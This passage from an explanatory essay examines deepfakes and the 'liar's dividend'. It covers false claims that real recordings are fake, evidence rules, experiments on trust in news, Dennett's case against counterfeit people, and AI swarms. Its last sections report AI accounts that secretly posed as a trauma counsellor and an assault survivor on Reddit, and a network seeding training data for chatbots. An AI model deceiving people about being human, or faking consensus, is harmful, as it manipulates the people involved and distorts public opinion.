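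The gain is about ten times what Schiff and colleagues found when they compared a denial with an apology, but much of it may be due to the apology. A politician who apologises for slurred speech more or less confirms that something was wrong, which almost certainly lowers people's opinion of them. The researchers' own analysis supports this explanation, because only about a sixth of the gain came through people's suspicion that the video was manipulated. Slurred speech is also unusually easy to blame on editing, since anyone can slow down a clip. The German participants had no prior opinion of these politicians and could not vote for them.

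Still, the experiment shows that a few sentences from the accused can make people doubt a genuine video, which earlier results had seemed to rule out. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, well before the generators in the DF26 test appeared. The conclusion that video resists denial was reasonable in 2021, but it would be unwise to rely on it now. A better test would compare politicians calling a video a deepfake with politicians staying silent, using a scandal that voters care about and participants who have seen what current software can do.

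### What happened to real denials

On 1 September 2025 a video spread online of someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. Donald Trump told reporters the next day that it was "probably AI-generated", and argued that the windows were armoured and did not open. A few hours earlier, a White House official had told *Time* that the video showed a contractor doing regular maintenance while the president was away (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Smith (2025) reports that Trump then added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." Because the video caused little scandal, the episode provides little evidence of how much a denial can protect a politician, but it shows that a president had thought of the strategy and was willing to describe it in public.

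Sometimes the audience mistakes a real recording for a fake. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* describes how AI-generated videos of the 2026 Iran war led people to misidentify real videos as fake, including one from the Israeli prime minister. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), a Greek article on the liar's dividend by Βλαχάκης (2026), also names Benjamin Netanyahu among its examples. In this case, the doubt could hurt the person in the video rather than help him. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

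Vaguer denials are harder to disprove. Four days after riots in France on 17 October 2026, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery and false stories about the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he did not say which images he meant. Macron may well have been right about some of them, and nobody has shown that he was dismissing real footage. But journalists cannot check an image that a politician hasn't identified, so a sweeping claim like this can cast doubt on genuine recordings with no risk of being proved wrong. Dastis's remark about old photographs was hard to disprove for the same reason.

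Audio experts contradicted Fouts's denial, and Trump's own staff contradicted his. These cases don't show that false denials usually fail, because researchers can only list a denial as false once somebody has established that the recording was real. If a politician's denial keeps a genuine clip in dispute, it never appears on the list. Schiff and colleagues mention a sex video that supposedly showed the Brazilian governor João Doria. People have argued about whether it was real or a deepfake, so his denial could be either a successful lie or the truth.

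Evidence from outside the recording is usually what defeats a denial. In September 2026, when people suspected that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians was fake, fact-checkers traced it to a podcast from the previous summer (Lead Stories, *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). Six detection tools also classified the video as genuine, but the podcast is much better evidence because detectors can perform very badly on output from unfamiliar generators. When a bystander has the only recording of a bribe, there is no earlier source to trace it to.

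### Deepfake claims in court

False denials should be harder to sustain in court, where judges can compel witnesses to testify and examine files. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, the dead driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements he had made on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were authentic, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for their public statements, and provisionally ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

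Most defendants' words are not so well documented. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines the problem at the International Criminal Court, where a commander might claim that someone cloned the voice on a recording of an unlawful order, or a militia leader might claim that someone planted or altered a video found on social media. The article calls such a challenge "synthetic doubt" and argues that it can help the defence even if the judges reject it. Presumably this is because the prosecution must spend time and money on experts, and may drop weaker recordings rather than defend them.

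The effect of claiming without evidence that a recording is fake depends on who has to prove what. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is genuine. A witness who was present can often meet this low standard by saying that the video shows what happened. The other side can still tell the jury that the recording is fake.

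The committee that drafts these rules has considered adding a provision on deepfakes. Under its draft, a party who alleged that AI had fabricated an item would first have to offer evidence of that. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This would stop a lawyer from triggering an inquiry merely by pointing out that deepfakes exist. In 2025 the committee decided to keep the draft in reserve. It published another proposal that year, Rule 707, but that rule concerns evidence that a party openly presents as machine output, so it would not help a judge decide whether a video is a forgery.

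Jurors may be too ready to accept the suggestion that a real recording is fake. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on photographs typical of everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels. They paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 synthetic versions from six image generators, and each person judged ten real and ten synthetic photographs. Participants missed 34.6 per cent of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs.

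People called 51.3 per cent of real receipts fake, the highest rate of any category. The lowest was 27.5 per cent, for photographs of product defects. The slowest fifth of answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the fastest fifth, probably because people hesitated over the difficult pictures. People could judge their own accuracy to some extent, and were right 82 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain.

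The participants knew beforehand that some of the pictures might be AI-generated. A lawyer who calls a genuine recording a deepfake would give a jury the same warning. The study had no group without that warning, so it can't show how many of the rejections the warning caused. A real jury would also hear from witnesses, see other documents, and discuss the case before deciding.

Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of the models labelled any real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44 per cent of the fakes, and only 5.9 per cent of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. If a photograph is equally likely to be real or from that generator, a verdict of "real" raises the probability that it is real from 50 to about 52 per cent. A verdict of "fake" would be strong evidence of forgery,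 but a tenant whose real photograph of a leaking ceiling is dismissed as fake needs evidence that it is real. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

Tan and colleagues conclude that courts should treat visual evidence as "inherently contestable". That makes sense as a defence against forgers. In one early case they cite, a California court rejected an AI-generated video that purported to show a real witness, and penalised its submission. But if anyone can contest any picture without giving a reason, much of the burden will fall on people with genuine evidence. The draft deepfake rule deals with this by requiring the challenger to give reasons first.

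A rule of evidence doesn't help in disputes that never reach a judge. Online shops, insurers and landlords decide many small claims from a few photographs, often quickly and without seeing the object. Suppose a customer sends a genuine picture of a smashed 60-euro lamp and the seller replies that it looks AI-generated. Hiring an expert would cost more than the lamp, so the seller can keep the money without persuading anyone that the picture is fake.

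## Trust in authentic news and footage

A seller who claims that a genuine photograph of a broken lamp is AI-generated has money to gain. People with nothing to gain may also start to doubt genuine pictures because they have seen convincing fakes, fallen for one, or heard that fakes are everywhere. Spillover is any effect that fakes, warnings or labels have on trust in genuine material. It could reach far more people than the fakes do, since a news report about forged clips can lead people who have never seen one to doubt genuine footage.

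People who lose trust may reject an authentic clip, rate newspapers lower in a survey, or stop reading them, but one reaction can occur without the others. In one large experiment, a quiz showed readers of a German newspaper how good AI pictures had become. Afterward, they trusted the newspaper slightly less but read it slightly more.

### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened after the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* invited readers to take a short picture quiz. The Munich-based newspaper is Germany's largest apart from the tabloids, and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, it invited subscribers by email and showed a pop-up invitation to 1 per cent of website visitors. The quiz drew 17,199 participants, 16,195 of them subscribers.

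About half the readers, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image. They had to say whether the left, the right, both or neither was AI-generated. The other half saw only real photographs, including the originals that the researchers had altered for the AI quiz, and had to say which countries the photographs came from.

Readers answered 88 per cent of the country questions correctly but only 28 per cent of the AI questions. Guessing at random among the four answers would have scored 25 per cent. More than a third of those who took the AI quiz got every pair wrong, and about one in 40 got every pair right. The "both" and "neither" options made the quiz harder than a choice between two pictures, but its purpose was to make readers aware of the difficulty.

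The newspaper then asked everyone how problematic they found it that people can now create and spread realistic disinformation so easily. Readers who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned by 0.31 SD, or about 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 6. The average answer was already 5.6, which left little room for a larger rise.

Readers also rated their trust in six news sources from 0 to 3. Those who had taken the AI quiz gave every source a lower average rating, including the newspaper that had sent them the quiz.

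| Source | Average trust after the country quiz (0 to 3) | Change after the AI quiz, in points | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), reports an overall fall in trust of 0.1 SD, while the group's July 2026 slides report about 0.05. Both figures probably come from the same answers. The six falls, measured separately, average a little under 0.06 SD. Combining each reader's six marks into one score evens out some of the differences between readers, so a fall of similar size in points equals 0.09 SD. Either way, the effect is small. The fall in the *Süddeutsche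 Zeitung*'s average mark was about the same as if one reader in 50 had taken off a single point.

### More visits and fewer cancellations

The researchers could link about 6,000 of the readers to records of their activity on the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had seen the AI pictures visited 2.5 per cent more often than the others. The increase then shrank, and from the sixth day the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance. The increase came from people who already read the paper heavily, while light readers did not change their habits. It was clearer among people who had previously shown little interest in politics than among those who followed it closely. They read more about politics and the economy, but not noticeably more about sport.

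The effect on subscriptions appeared more slowly. The researchers found no significant difference after two months, but after five months the share of subscribers who had stayed was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group. About 2.9 per cent of that group had cancelled, compared with about 4.1 per cent of the other group. Campante and colleagues describe this as a drop in cancellations of about a third and value it at €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

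Relatively few people account for that result. Of the 6,158 subscribers in the study, roughly 89 cancelled in one group and 126 in the other, a difference of 37, if the two groups were about equal in size. Allowing for chance, the true difference could plausibly be between about 8 and 65. The plan the researchers registered in advance, Campante (2025), *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, lists longer-term subscription behaviour among the main outcomes, so they did not choose this measure after seeing the results. However, the public version of the plan doesn't say how many months they would wait.

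The difference in difficulty between the quizzes could also have affected behaviour. Readers rated the AI quiz 4.7 out of 6 for difficulty and the country quiz 1.5, and a humbling quiz on any subject might prompt people to return to their newspaper. Campante and colleagues checked this by comparing people within the country group, and found that those who had struggled behaved much like those who hadn't. This is some evidence against the difficulty explanation, although hardly anyone found the country quiz very difficult.

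Readers may also have stayed because they appreciated the newspaper's help with a problem, not because AI had made other sources look worse. Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) outlines a larger trial that the same newspaper ran in September and October 2025. The newspaper divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One received an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. Comparing the last two groups should show how much readers respond to any email from the newspaper. The trial is complete, but its registry entry gives no results.

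The concern that the first quiz caused does not seem to have lasted. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference in concern between those who had taken the AI quiz and those who had not. The estimate was −0.02 SD, precise enough to rule out anything close to the original rise of 0.31 SD. Differences in trust were also within the range of chance, but the survey was a poor test of trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* because almost everyone gave the newspaper the top rating (the average was 2.997 out of 3).

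A single quiz a year earlier is little exposure, and people who see convincing fakes every week might not recover between them. The follow-up makes the subscription result harder to explain, because the extra visits faded within days but the gap in cancellations kept widening for months. A few readers who were thinking of leaving may have changed their minds soon after the quiz and kept subscribing out of habit, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

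### Why demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple economic model in which readers want accurate information but every source contains some errors. The model measures these errors by their variance, which is their average squared size if the errors average zero. As a source's variance grows, fewer people want it. Generative AI raises a source's variance by Δ, or by only a fraction α of Δ if the source is a newspaper that checks its pictures.

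To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a newspaper has a variance of 1, a social media feed has a variance of 4, and AI adds 3. Suppose also that readers weight each source in inverse proportion to its variance, the usual way to combine independent measurements.

| Situation | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
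| Newspaper stops none of the added error | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Newspaper stops half of it | 2.5 | 7 | 74% |
| Newspaper stops five-sixths of it | 1.5 | 7 | 82% |

The newspaper is less accurate in each of the last three rows than it was at the start, so readers are right to trust it less. But in the last row they rely on it more than before, because the feed's accuracy has fallen much further. With these numbers, the newspaper gains readers only if it stops more than three-quarters of the added error, and with weaker checks it loses both readers and trust.

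Campante had expected something like this. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes his reasoning that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". He wondered whether the quiz would make people more willing to pay for news they trusted. The quiz did not change what readers said in the survey they would pay, but slightly more of those who took it kept paying. Actual behaviour is usually better evidence than survey answers, but the model would be more convincing if the two had agreed.

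The trust ratings don't clearly support the model either. If other sources were deteriorating faster than the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, their ratings should have fallen more. In points, the ratings for *Bild* and Instagram did, but TikTok's fell by about as much as the newspaper's. In standard deviations, all six ratings fell by similar amounts. The scale may obscure a difference, since readers had already rated TikTok and X close to zero and could hardly go lower.

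In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking and what to charge. The better outlets spend more on checking and can raise their prices as fakes spread. This would give publishers a commercial reason to verify pictures. The higher prices also resemble Ferrara's "epistemic tax", since readers who can't afford a subscription would be left with sources that are getting worse.

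The experiment gives some support to Ferrara's prediction that people will turn to channels that can vouch for their material. It is weaker evidence about shared reality, because nearly all of these readers had already chosen the same newspaper and rated it close to the maximum. They rated *Bild*, which has a far larger readership, below 1 out of 3. Nobody has run the same quiz on *Bild*'s readers. If they responded by relying more on *Bild*, both papers might keep their subscribers while their readers shared even fewer sources.

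### Warnings and the difference between doubt and skill

Newspaper readers judged whole outlets. Other experiments have asked people to judge individual stories and clips, so researchers can tell whether a warning makes people better at distinguishing real from fake or only makes them doubt everything more.

In two American experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. Those warned were more likely to call the videos fake, even when they were real, and were no better at identifying the manipulated ones. The researchers pointed out that information about deepfakes could help someone dismiss a real video, even if deepfakes persuaded nobody.

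*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a warning about newer AI tools had a similar effect in a November 2023 study of 897 Canadian adults. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched the same tools produce a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes, and a third saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether each event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were AI-generated falsehoods.

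People who had seen the Putin video had 16 per cent higher odds of calling an item false than people who had seen nothing, equivalent to a rise from 50 to about 54 per cent. The increase was about as large for genuine news as for false news, so they were no better at telling the two apart. The average d′, a measure of that ability, was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the warning, both close to guessing. Most people who saw the Putin video wrote that it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

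This evidence is a little weaker than it first looks, because the significant result comes from an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people. This tends to make chance differences look more reliable than they are. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated one response bias score for each person, the warned group still leaned further towards "false", but the difference was not significant. The video about art produced an effect between the other two, which the researchers could not distinguish from either. Still, the warning's effect is in the same direction as in the American experiments and close in size to what the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found. A 16 per cent increase in the odds corresponds to a shift of about 0.08 SD.

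A shift that small can still do more harm than good where fakes are rare. Suppose one story in 20 is false, and a warning makes people reject an extra 4 per cent of all the stories they see, true or false. Out of 1,000 stories, they would reject two more of the 50 false ones and 38 more of the 950 true ones. The same suspicion would do less harm during a crisis, when a much larger share of stories may be false.

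The warning in this experiment explained the threat but not how to recognise a fake. Training in spotting fakes might work better. Tulin and colleagues cite earlier work in which advice on spotting false news improved discernment, because belief in false stories fell more than belief in true ones. Genuine news still lost some credibility, which a measure of discernment alone would not have shown.

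People who had never heard of generative AI were also more likely than others to call news false, whether or not they had seen a video. This may be because people who know the tools have a better idea of their limits, but the two groups may also differ in many other ways.

### Seeing fakes and falling for them

Watching fakes can also make people lose trust, even if no one warns them about the danger. In the best-known early test, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, which the comedian Jordan Peele had voiced as a public warning. Some people saw the full video, in which Peele reveals that it is fake. Others saw shortened versions without the reveal.

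Few people in any group believed Obama had said the words. More than a third of those who saw a shortened version weren't sure, compared with a little over a quarter of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may be more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and that this uncertainty could lower trust.

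The second step, from uncertainty to distrust, is less well supported than the first. The researchers randomly assigned the videos, so the videos caused the difference in uncertainty, but they could not randomly assign uncertainty itself. People who already distrust social media may be more hesitant to say what they think of a strange clip. Everyone in the experiment also saw some version of the deepfake, so it can't show how they differed from people who saw none.

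A newer experiment did include such a group. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, showed 100 people either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed both groups human-made videos. The people who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and felt less confident in their own judgments, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were AI-generated. These viewers also reported feeling less socially connected.

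Some of that doubt is reasonable, since a person who has just watched several AI clips should expect more of them from the same source. The study tested people only on what came next in the same session, so it can't show whether they would also doubt a source that never shows fakes.

Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found that people generally considered news from reliable sources more credible and were more willing to share it, but that a plausible deepfake weakened this advantage. The effect was stronger when the deepfake carried a label, perhaps because the label drew attention to the presence of fakes.

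Being fooled by a fake may unsettle people more than just seeing one. A study summarised in *Newsletter Informationsintermediaere Vol. 16*, from the German media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, found that people who learned they had watched a deepfake became less confident in their ability to recognise one. That might be an improvement for many of them, since people often overestimate this ability. Losing this confidence also differs from losing trust in the news, and could even lead people to rely on someone they trust to check pictures for them.

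The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* results fit that possibility. The AI version raised concern by 0.31 points among readers who found their quiz hard, and increased their visits and the share who kept their subscriptions. Among readers who found their quiz easier, it raised concern by only 0.08 points and had no significant effect on visits or subscriptions. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, but they could not randomize who found a quiz hard, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

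People often pay no attention to where a picture comes from unless they are being tested on it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and participants had poor recall of where the picture had come from. The experiments that warn people about fakes make them think about fakery, so they probably overstate how much a single AI picture reduces an ordinary reader's trust, though they may understate the effect of hundreds of such pictures and years of headlines about them.

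### Real footage doubted during a war

Laboratory studies can't show whether people reject genuine footage when they care about the subject and nobody has asked them to judge it. The war in Ukraine provided an early example of people doing so. John Twomey and colleagues collected 4,869 Twitter posts about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. Their 2023 study found that much of the misinformation in these posts came from people calling real media deepfakes. Some users claimed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them.

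Only a handful of notable deepfakes had appeared in the war by then, so knowing that deepfakes existed was evidently enough for people to dismiss footage they did not want to believe. But Twomey and colleagues studied only posts that mentioned deepfakes, and most people who accepted the war videos they watched would have had no reason to write one. The study therefore shows that this kind of doubt existed, but not how common it was.

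It is also hard to know how many of these people would have believed the footage if deepfakes did not exist. Someone who thinks a president is dead needs an explanation for each new video of that president. A generation ago, they might have said that the broadcaster was showing old tape or had hired a double.

### What surveys of trust show

If spillover were large and lasting, it should eventually appear in public surveys. Trust in news has fallen. Each year, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford asks people whether they agree that most news can be trusted most of the time. In its 2026 report, 37 per cent agreed across 48 markets, the lowest figure since 2015. In the United States, 25 per cent agreed.

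According to heise online's *Studie: KI-Videos untergraben Vertrauen in Bewegtbild massiv* (2026), a German study from October 2026 found that AI videos are massively undermining trust in moving images, that most Germans fall for deepfakes, and that people therefore want strict labelling rules. Because the study concerns video in particular, it is more relevant to whether recordings still count as evidence than a survey about "the news" is. But it also found that people increasingly get their news from online creators, who don't usually have an editor or a picture desk. A person who gets more news from them therefore has a reason to trust video less, even if none of it is synthetic.

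People's own explanations are also weak evidence of a cause. Someone who says AI has made them trust video less is reporting a belief about why their opinion changed. That belief may be correct, but it may also come from the many articles they have read predicting this effect.

### Why the fall is hard to trace to AI

The most obvious difficulty with blaming synthetic media for low trust in news is the timing. The Reuters Institute's average for trust in news was already down to 38 per cent in early 2020, one point above the 2026 figure. It rose to 44 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell to 40 per cent by 2023 and stayed there until 2025. For most of that period, ordinary people could not make convincing synthetic video. In the United States, the figure was 26 per cent in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and recovered to 32 per cent in 2023 as image generators and chatbots were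 becoming popular.

A longer American series shows a much larger fall in trust. The pollster Gallup found that about 70 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media in the early 1970s. The figure was 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025. Most of the decline happened before the word "deepfake" appeared, so AI did not cause that part of it.

Politics explains some of the decline in trust in news. In Gallup's surveys, trust among Republicans fell from 32 per cent in 2015 to 14 per cent in 2016, the year Trump first ran for president. By 2025 it was 8 per cent, compared with 51 per cent among Democrats. Supporters of both parties see AI videos, so synthetic media alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap. They could still widen it if one side were more inclined to treat unwelcome footage as fake.

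Trust in news also varies between countries far more than access to AI does. According to the Reuters Institute, 68 per cent of people in Finland trusted most news in 2015, and 67 per cent did in 2025. Over the same years, trust in Britain fell from 51 to 35 per cent. Finns could use the same video generators and social platforms as the British, so the availability of AI alone did not destroy trust in Finland, at least up to 2025.

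Asking people whether they trust most news is also a poor way to measure their trust in recordings. A person who says no may be thinking of biased reporters, a wealthy owner, clickbait headlines or too much coverage of a politician they dislike, and could still accept any video the broadcaster shows. Someone else might consider their newspaper excellent but no longer believe any clip a friend sends them. The first person's answer lowers the survey figure even though they trust recordings as much as before, while the second person trusts recordings much less but may leave the figure unchanged.

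The Reuters Institute also asks a more relevant question, whether people worry about telling what is real from what is fake in online news. The share who were concerned rose from 55 per cent in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2025, a small increase for a period in which fakes went from obvious to very hard to spot. People may already have been worried about older kinds of false stories, and AI may have replaced one reason for concern with another. The set of countries surveyed has also grown, from 12 in 2015 to 48, so long-term comparisons of the averages are approximate.

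None of this rules out AI as a cause of the latest fall. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the average dropped from 40 to 37 per cent. If trust follows a bell curve, a shift of only about 0.08 SD in everyone's trust would produce that drop, which is about the size of the effect that a three-question quiz had on newspaper readers. Sora and several rival generators put realistic video into millions of feeds in the months between the two surveys. A fall of this size is what one might expect if those videos affected the public as much as the quiz affected readers, and the effect had not yet worn off.

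But a shift that small could just as easily have other causes. In the United States, where trust fell from 30 to 25 per cent, the president spent much of 2025 attacking news organisations and sued several of them. More people everywhere were also getting news from short videos and chatbots instead of directly from publishers.

Separating these causes would require asking the same people the same questions about recordings over several years, while tracking how many fakes they had seen. Comparing countries that got a video generator at different times might also help. Sora, for instance, first opened only in the United States and Canada, but its clips were on other platforms within hours. People elsewhere soon saw them too, so the comparison would probably miss much of the effect.

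## Synthetic people and false impressions of public opinion

People who doubt a clip of the mayor taking cash may read the comments to see what others think, but some of the commenters may be fake too. Unlike a forged clip, a synthetic person can answer questions. An account in the name of a local nurse might post about football and bus routes for six months, then mention having seen the mayor taking the cash. If a neighbour asks which evening that was, the software can give a date and repeat it when somebody asks again a month later. By then the account has a reputation. Whoever runs it can also run 30 more that appear to belong to people who don't know one another.

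Synthetic people can mislead the public by persuading the people they talk to, or by making an opinion look more common than it is. A chatbot can change minds even when everyone knows what it is. But it can make an opinion look more common only if people mistake it for a person, because nobody would count a known chatbot when estimating what other people think.

### Dennett's argument against counterfeit people

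Daniel Dennett made the best-known case against disguised AI in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs its logic on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Societies punish counterfeiters severely because fake money undermines the trust on which society depends.
2. AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people who can pass for real ones online.
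3. People, including experts, find it almost impossible not to treat something that talks sensibly as a person.
4. Counterfeit people will therefore damage trust between real people, even if there are reliable ways to expose them, because everyone will always have to check.
5. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Powerful companies and governments can use counterfeit people to exploit citizens' fears, until citizens accept their own subjugation or stop paying attention.
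6. The law should therefore ban making counterfeit people or passing them along, with severe penalties.

In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) disputes the first step. He argues that fake money mainly hurt the sovereign, who wanted control over the currency in which people paid taxes, and that it sometimes even helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Danaher takes up a related distinction from a reader of Schliesser's post. A coin made of cheap metal makes people suspicious of all coins, while a good coin from an unlicensed mint only costs the king money. The history is therefore less simple than Dennett suggests, but conceding this barely weakens his argument, because the first step is only an analogy. A fake citizen is also more like the coin made of cheap metal, since it passes for a person with an opinion and a vote when no such person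 exists.

Schliesser's objection to the fifth step is more damaging. He doubts that democracy has ever depended on informed consent, because voters in large societies can't know much about most policies. Parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants make up for some of what voters don't know, but they still need to know what the public wants. A party that mistakes 30 invented residents for a local revolt will change its policy in response, however well informed the real voters are. Dennett's fifth step survives Schliesser's objection if it is about accurate knowledge of public opinion rather than informed consent.

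Danaher questions the prediction in the fourth and fifth steps. AI people could also strengthen real people's control over their lives, for example as personal tutors, so Dennett has to assume that the harmful uses will outweigh the helpful ones. Danaher also argues that AI can threaten freedom in many forms, and that its resemblance to a person is not the main reason it does so. This second argument counts against the third step, and experiments on persuasion partly support the argument.

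Danaher also speculates that educated people may fear generative AI because they stand to lose an advantage, since some early studies found that it helped less skilled workers most. This might explain why the argument appeals to academics, but it doesn't refute any of the six steps. Danaher accepts that Dennett's other fears remain.

Other critics thought Dennett had contradicted his own philosophy. He had long argued that we can understand some systems by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the "intentional stance". On a strong reading, a system that we can reliably understand this way really does have beliefs, so a good enough counterfeit person would be a real one. This objection challenges the second step. Danaher replies that having beliefs is not enough to make something a person, and that powerful people could misuse an army of AI people even if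 they were persons. The question hardly matters for estimates of public opinion, because 30 accounts don't represent 30 independent opinions if one operator decides what they say, even if the software has beliefs.

Schliesser's final concern, the sixth step, is that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact and build a surveillance society, which would damage trust in another way. Any system that makes people prove they are human carries some of that risk.

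### How invented people distort a headcount

People often judge what is normal, and sometimes what is true, by how many others seem to believe it. This is usually sensible, because people who reach the same conclusion independently probably have some reason for it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns that AI accounts could exploit this habit by creating a "synthetic consensus".

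Suppose 100 real people are discussing the mayor online, and half of them think the mayor is corrupt. An operator adds 30 fake accounts that say the same. Now 80 of 130 accounts, or 62 per cent, call the mayor corrupt. An even split looks like a clear majority, though no real person has changed their mind. If ten of the mayor's defenders then feel outnumbered and stop posting, the share rises to 80 of 120, or 67 per cent.

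The effect on a reader can be much larger than those percentages suggest. Suppose a reader assumes each participant judges independently and has a 55 per cent chance of being right. One opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. Fifty opinions on each side cancel out, but 30 extra opinions that the mayor is guilty have a combined ratio of about 400, which would raise the reader's belief in the mayor's guilt from 50 per cent to 99.8 per cent. The correct ratio for those 30 accounts is 1, because the operator would have posted the same comments if the mayor were innocent. Real readers don't do this calculation, and they know that neighbours influence one another, but anyone who finds a large majority convincing is making a weaker form of the same inference.

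Readers who suspect fake accounts can ignore one side's lead in numbers, but they will then ignore real majorities too. If 80 genuine residents complain and 50 don't, an official can claim that 30 of the complaints came from bots and that the town is evenly divided. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to use such false accusations to discredit real users. The official would benefit in the same way as a politician who calls a genuine recording a deepfake.

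Fake content can also reach people indirectly, through chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that have few human readers. The network appears to be aimed mainly at software that collects text for training AI. A model trained on those copies might repeat their claims to people who have never heard of the network.

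### Synthetic people on real platforms

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there. These accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies, according to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*.

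These invented identities let the accounts appear to speak from experience, which an openly labelled chatbot can't do. Readers have good reason to take a trauma counsellor's testimony about what patients go through more seriously than the same argument from someone with no experience.

The researchers said the topic was so important that they had to do the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The information scientist Casey Fiesler called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before (Ho, *Washington Post*, 2025). The moderators argued that the deception was unnecessary, because OpenAI had used the forum's data to study persuasion without experimenting on people who had not consented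 (Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, also call the experiment unethical but defend such research if it is done openly.

The experiment showed whether users would notice disguised accounts in a live discussion, which OpenAI's method could not do because it relied on old forum data. But it is better evidence that AI accounts can pass unnoticed than that they can change many minds, because the researchers decided not to publish their results and people on the forum had asked to have their minds changed.

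Software can also give a false impression of what real politicians think. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues used a language model to answer questions from the BBC programme *Question Time* in the names of people who had appeared on it. Half were politicians, and the rest included journalists and business people. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), reports that 948 British adults rated the invented answers as more authentic than the real ones. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations when participants saw one answer at a time, but 0.22 when they compared the two side by side.

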